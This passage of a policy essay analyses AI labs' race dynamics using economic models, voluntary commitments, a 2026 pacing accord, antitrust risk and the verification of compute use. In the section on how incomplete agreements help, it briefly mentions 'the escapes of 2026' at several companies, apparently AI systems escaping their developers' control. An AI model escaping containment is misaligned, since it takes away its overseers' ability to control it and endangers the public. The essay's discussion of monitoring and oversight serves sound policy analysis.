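This version of the model keeps the total danger at a given speed the same however many laboratories there are, and adding laboratories makes each one race harder. Two would take about 28 months, and four or five would take less than 15. With more rivals, a laboratory bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more competitors to take the prize from. If each new laboratory instead adds its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tried.

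In the model, when there are four or five laboratories, each uses 95% of its computing for capability research and 5% for safety. None is left for serving customers, whose payments the model leaves out. Google and Microsoft earn most of their money from customers, so they would presumably use well under 95% for capability research.

One laboratory achieves much less by slowing down alone than all three would together. If it cut its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That 18-point fall is large, but it is only about a quarter of what the same rule achieves when it binds everyone. On Gan's formulas, the laboratory that slowed down would also finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from a third to about 1%.

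If every laboratory immediately shared its capability findings, none could get ahead, so they would have no reason to race and would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan points out that in practice laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and that publication also helps foreign rivals. Google has instead been holding papers back since 2023.

### What the companies have agreed since 2023

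On 21 July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All seven promised to test their models before release, protect them from theft, share information about risks and help people recognise material made by AI. Five days later, the four named companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and common standards. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

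The Forum is close to what Askell and colleagues had proposed, since its members work together on shared safety problems and can learn more about each other's intentions. But neither the Forum nor the commitments limited how fast anyone developed AI, and Google went on training Gemini that summer.

Companies came closest to promising a slowdown at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including Microsoft and Google, promised to set limits on severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits. But each company sets its own limits, and its promise applies even if its rivals keep developing. If only one firm kept its promise, it would be in the position of Gan's careful laboratory.

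### The calls for pacing in 2026

By the summer of 2026, some laboratories were slowing down on their own. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology columnist Siegler (2026) compared the situation that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. OpenAI had paused development of some models while it dealt with safety problems, and it called this "pacing". Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test frontier models from across the industry.

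In September, Amodei argued publicly for slowing capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported him. Their agreement was remarkable because Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI partly to stop Hassabis from building AGI first. 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had also signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development.

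Statements like these are easy to make, but they may still matter. If the risk is in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and a public statement can change that expectation. If firms privately think the risk is below that range, they will race regardless of what they have said.

We can't tell from Google's budget which of these is true. A few weeks after Hassabis supported pacing, Alphabet still expected its capital expenditure to rise significantly in 2027. That looks like racing, but Google could use the new data centres to serve customers, and in Gan's model a common rule moves computing from capability research to customers.

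On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, keep an internal team to check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits.

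The accord also leaves each company free to choose its speed, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. To test what audits might achieve, he calculates what would happen if every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%, because the laboratories race faster and cancel part of the benefit. In this calculation too, the laboratories end up with no computing left for customers, so Gan probably exaggerates how much of the benefit they would cancel. His conclusion about the accord doesn't depend on the calculation, since an auditor who confirms that a model is safe gives nobody a reason to delay the next one.

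### Microsoft and others outside the accord

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed the accord, but that alone doesn't show that either opposes pacing. Siegler wrote in August that the heads of both companies had said they were content for others to lead at the frontier. He pointed out that this is easier to say when a company isn't at the frontier and owns large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Both were also still trying to build frontier models.

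A slowdown would give Microsoft more time to catch up, but it might also reduce OpenAI's revenue, of which Microsoft receives a share. Microsoft's behavior so far resembles that of the follower in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which races until it catches up with the leader. In the model, the leader accepts this because it expects the follower to slow down afterwards, but Microsoft has not promised OpenAI or Google that it would do so.

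The economists' models also differ on how much an incomplete agreement would help. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most capable firm's AI model creates danger, so restraint by the other firms achieves nothing if one leading firm keeps racing. Gan assumes that each laboratory adds its own danger, so each one that slows down makes everyone a little safer. Gan's assumption seems to fit accidents like the escapes of 2026 better, since they happened at several companies. If the main danger is the first AI model able to cause a much larger disaster, an agreement that left out one leading firm or a Chinese laboratory close to the frontier would only delay that disaster until the outsider built such a model.

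### Competition law and the charge of a cartel

Competitors who agree to hold back their products usually break competition law, even if they never discuss prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete in cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. The Commission treated this agreement to limit technical development as a cartel. Two AI companies that agreed to train smaller models would have to explain why their case was different.

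AI companies could reasonably answer that the carmakers' agreement made the air dirtier, while pacing is meant to make AI safer. But a court might reject that argument, and few company lawyers would want to take the risk. Agreements on safety standards are less legally risky. Gan cites US Justice Department guidance under which the authorities weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against the harm to competition. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the regular meetings planned under the accord may still raise antitrust concerns. A speed limit set by law would avoid most of this problem, because companies wouldn't have to agree on it among themselves.

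Some critics think the real purpose of the slowdown is to protect profits. The writer Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm backs AI start-ups, have both warned that government intervention could mainly benefit the incumbents. Siegler lists other suspicions, including that the laboratories want to control their spending before selling shares to the public, and that they have run out of computing power.

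Several of these motives could be real at once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down only because a disaster would end their profits, so a selfish motive doesn't show that the danger is invented. The terms of an agreement would be better evidence. The critics would probably be right if it made every new developer wait for a licence or let members discuss what they charge. An agreement that limited only the most advanced research would still let smaller companies catch up and everyone compete on price.

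### How closely anyone would have to look

Even a legal agreement would need inspectors, because a laboratory would have a strong reason to cheat. Suppose that all three laboratories agree to use 0.06% of their computing for capability research and that one secretly uses 5%. By Gan's formulas, that laboratory would finish in about 33 months instead of 69, and its chance of winning the prize would rise from a third to nearly 90%. Inspectors would therefore have to detect a company misusing one-twentieth of its chips. Counting the chips or measuring the electricity they use would not be enough, because the same chips can serve customers or train a model.

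Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outsiders such as METR's staff who work inside a company and can see its models before release. Their presence would shorten the time a rival could race in secret. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The evaluators could reassure rivals about Anthropic and OpenAI, but they would learn nothing about what Google or Microsoft was training unless those companies let them in too.
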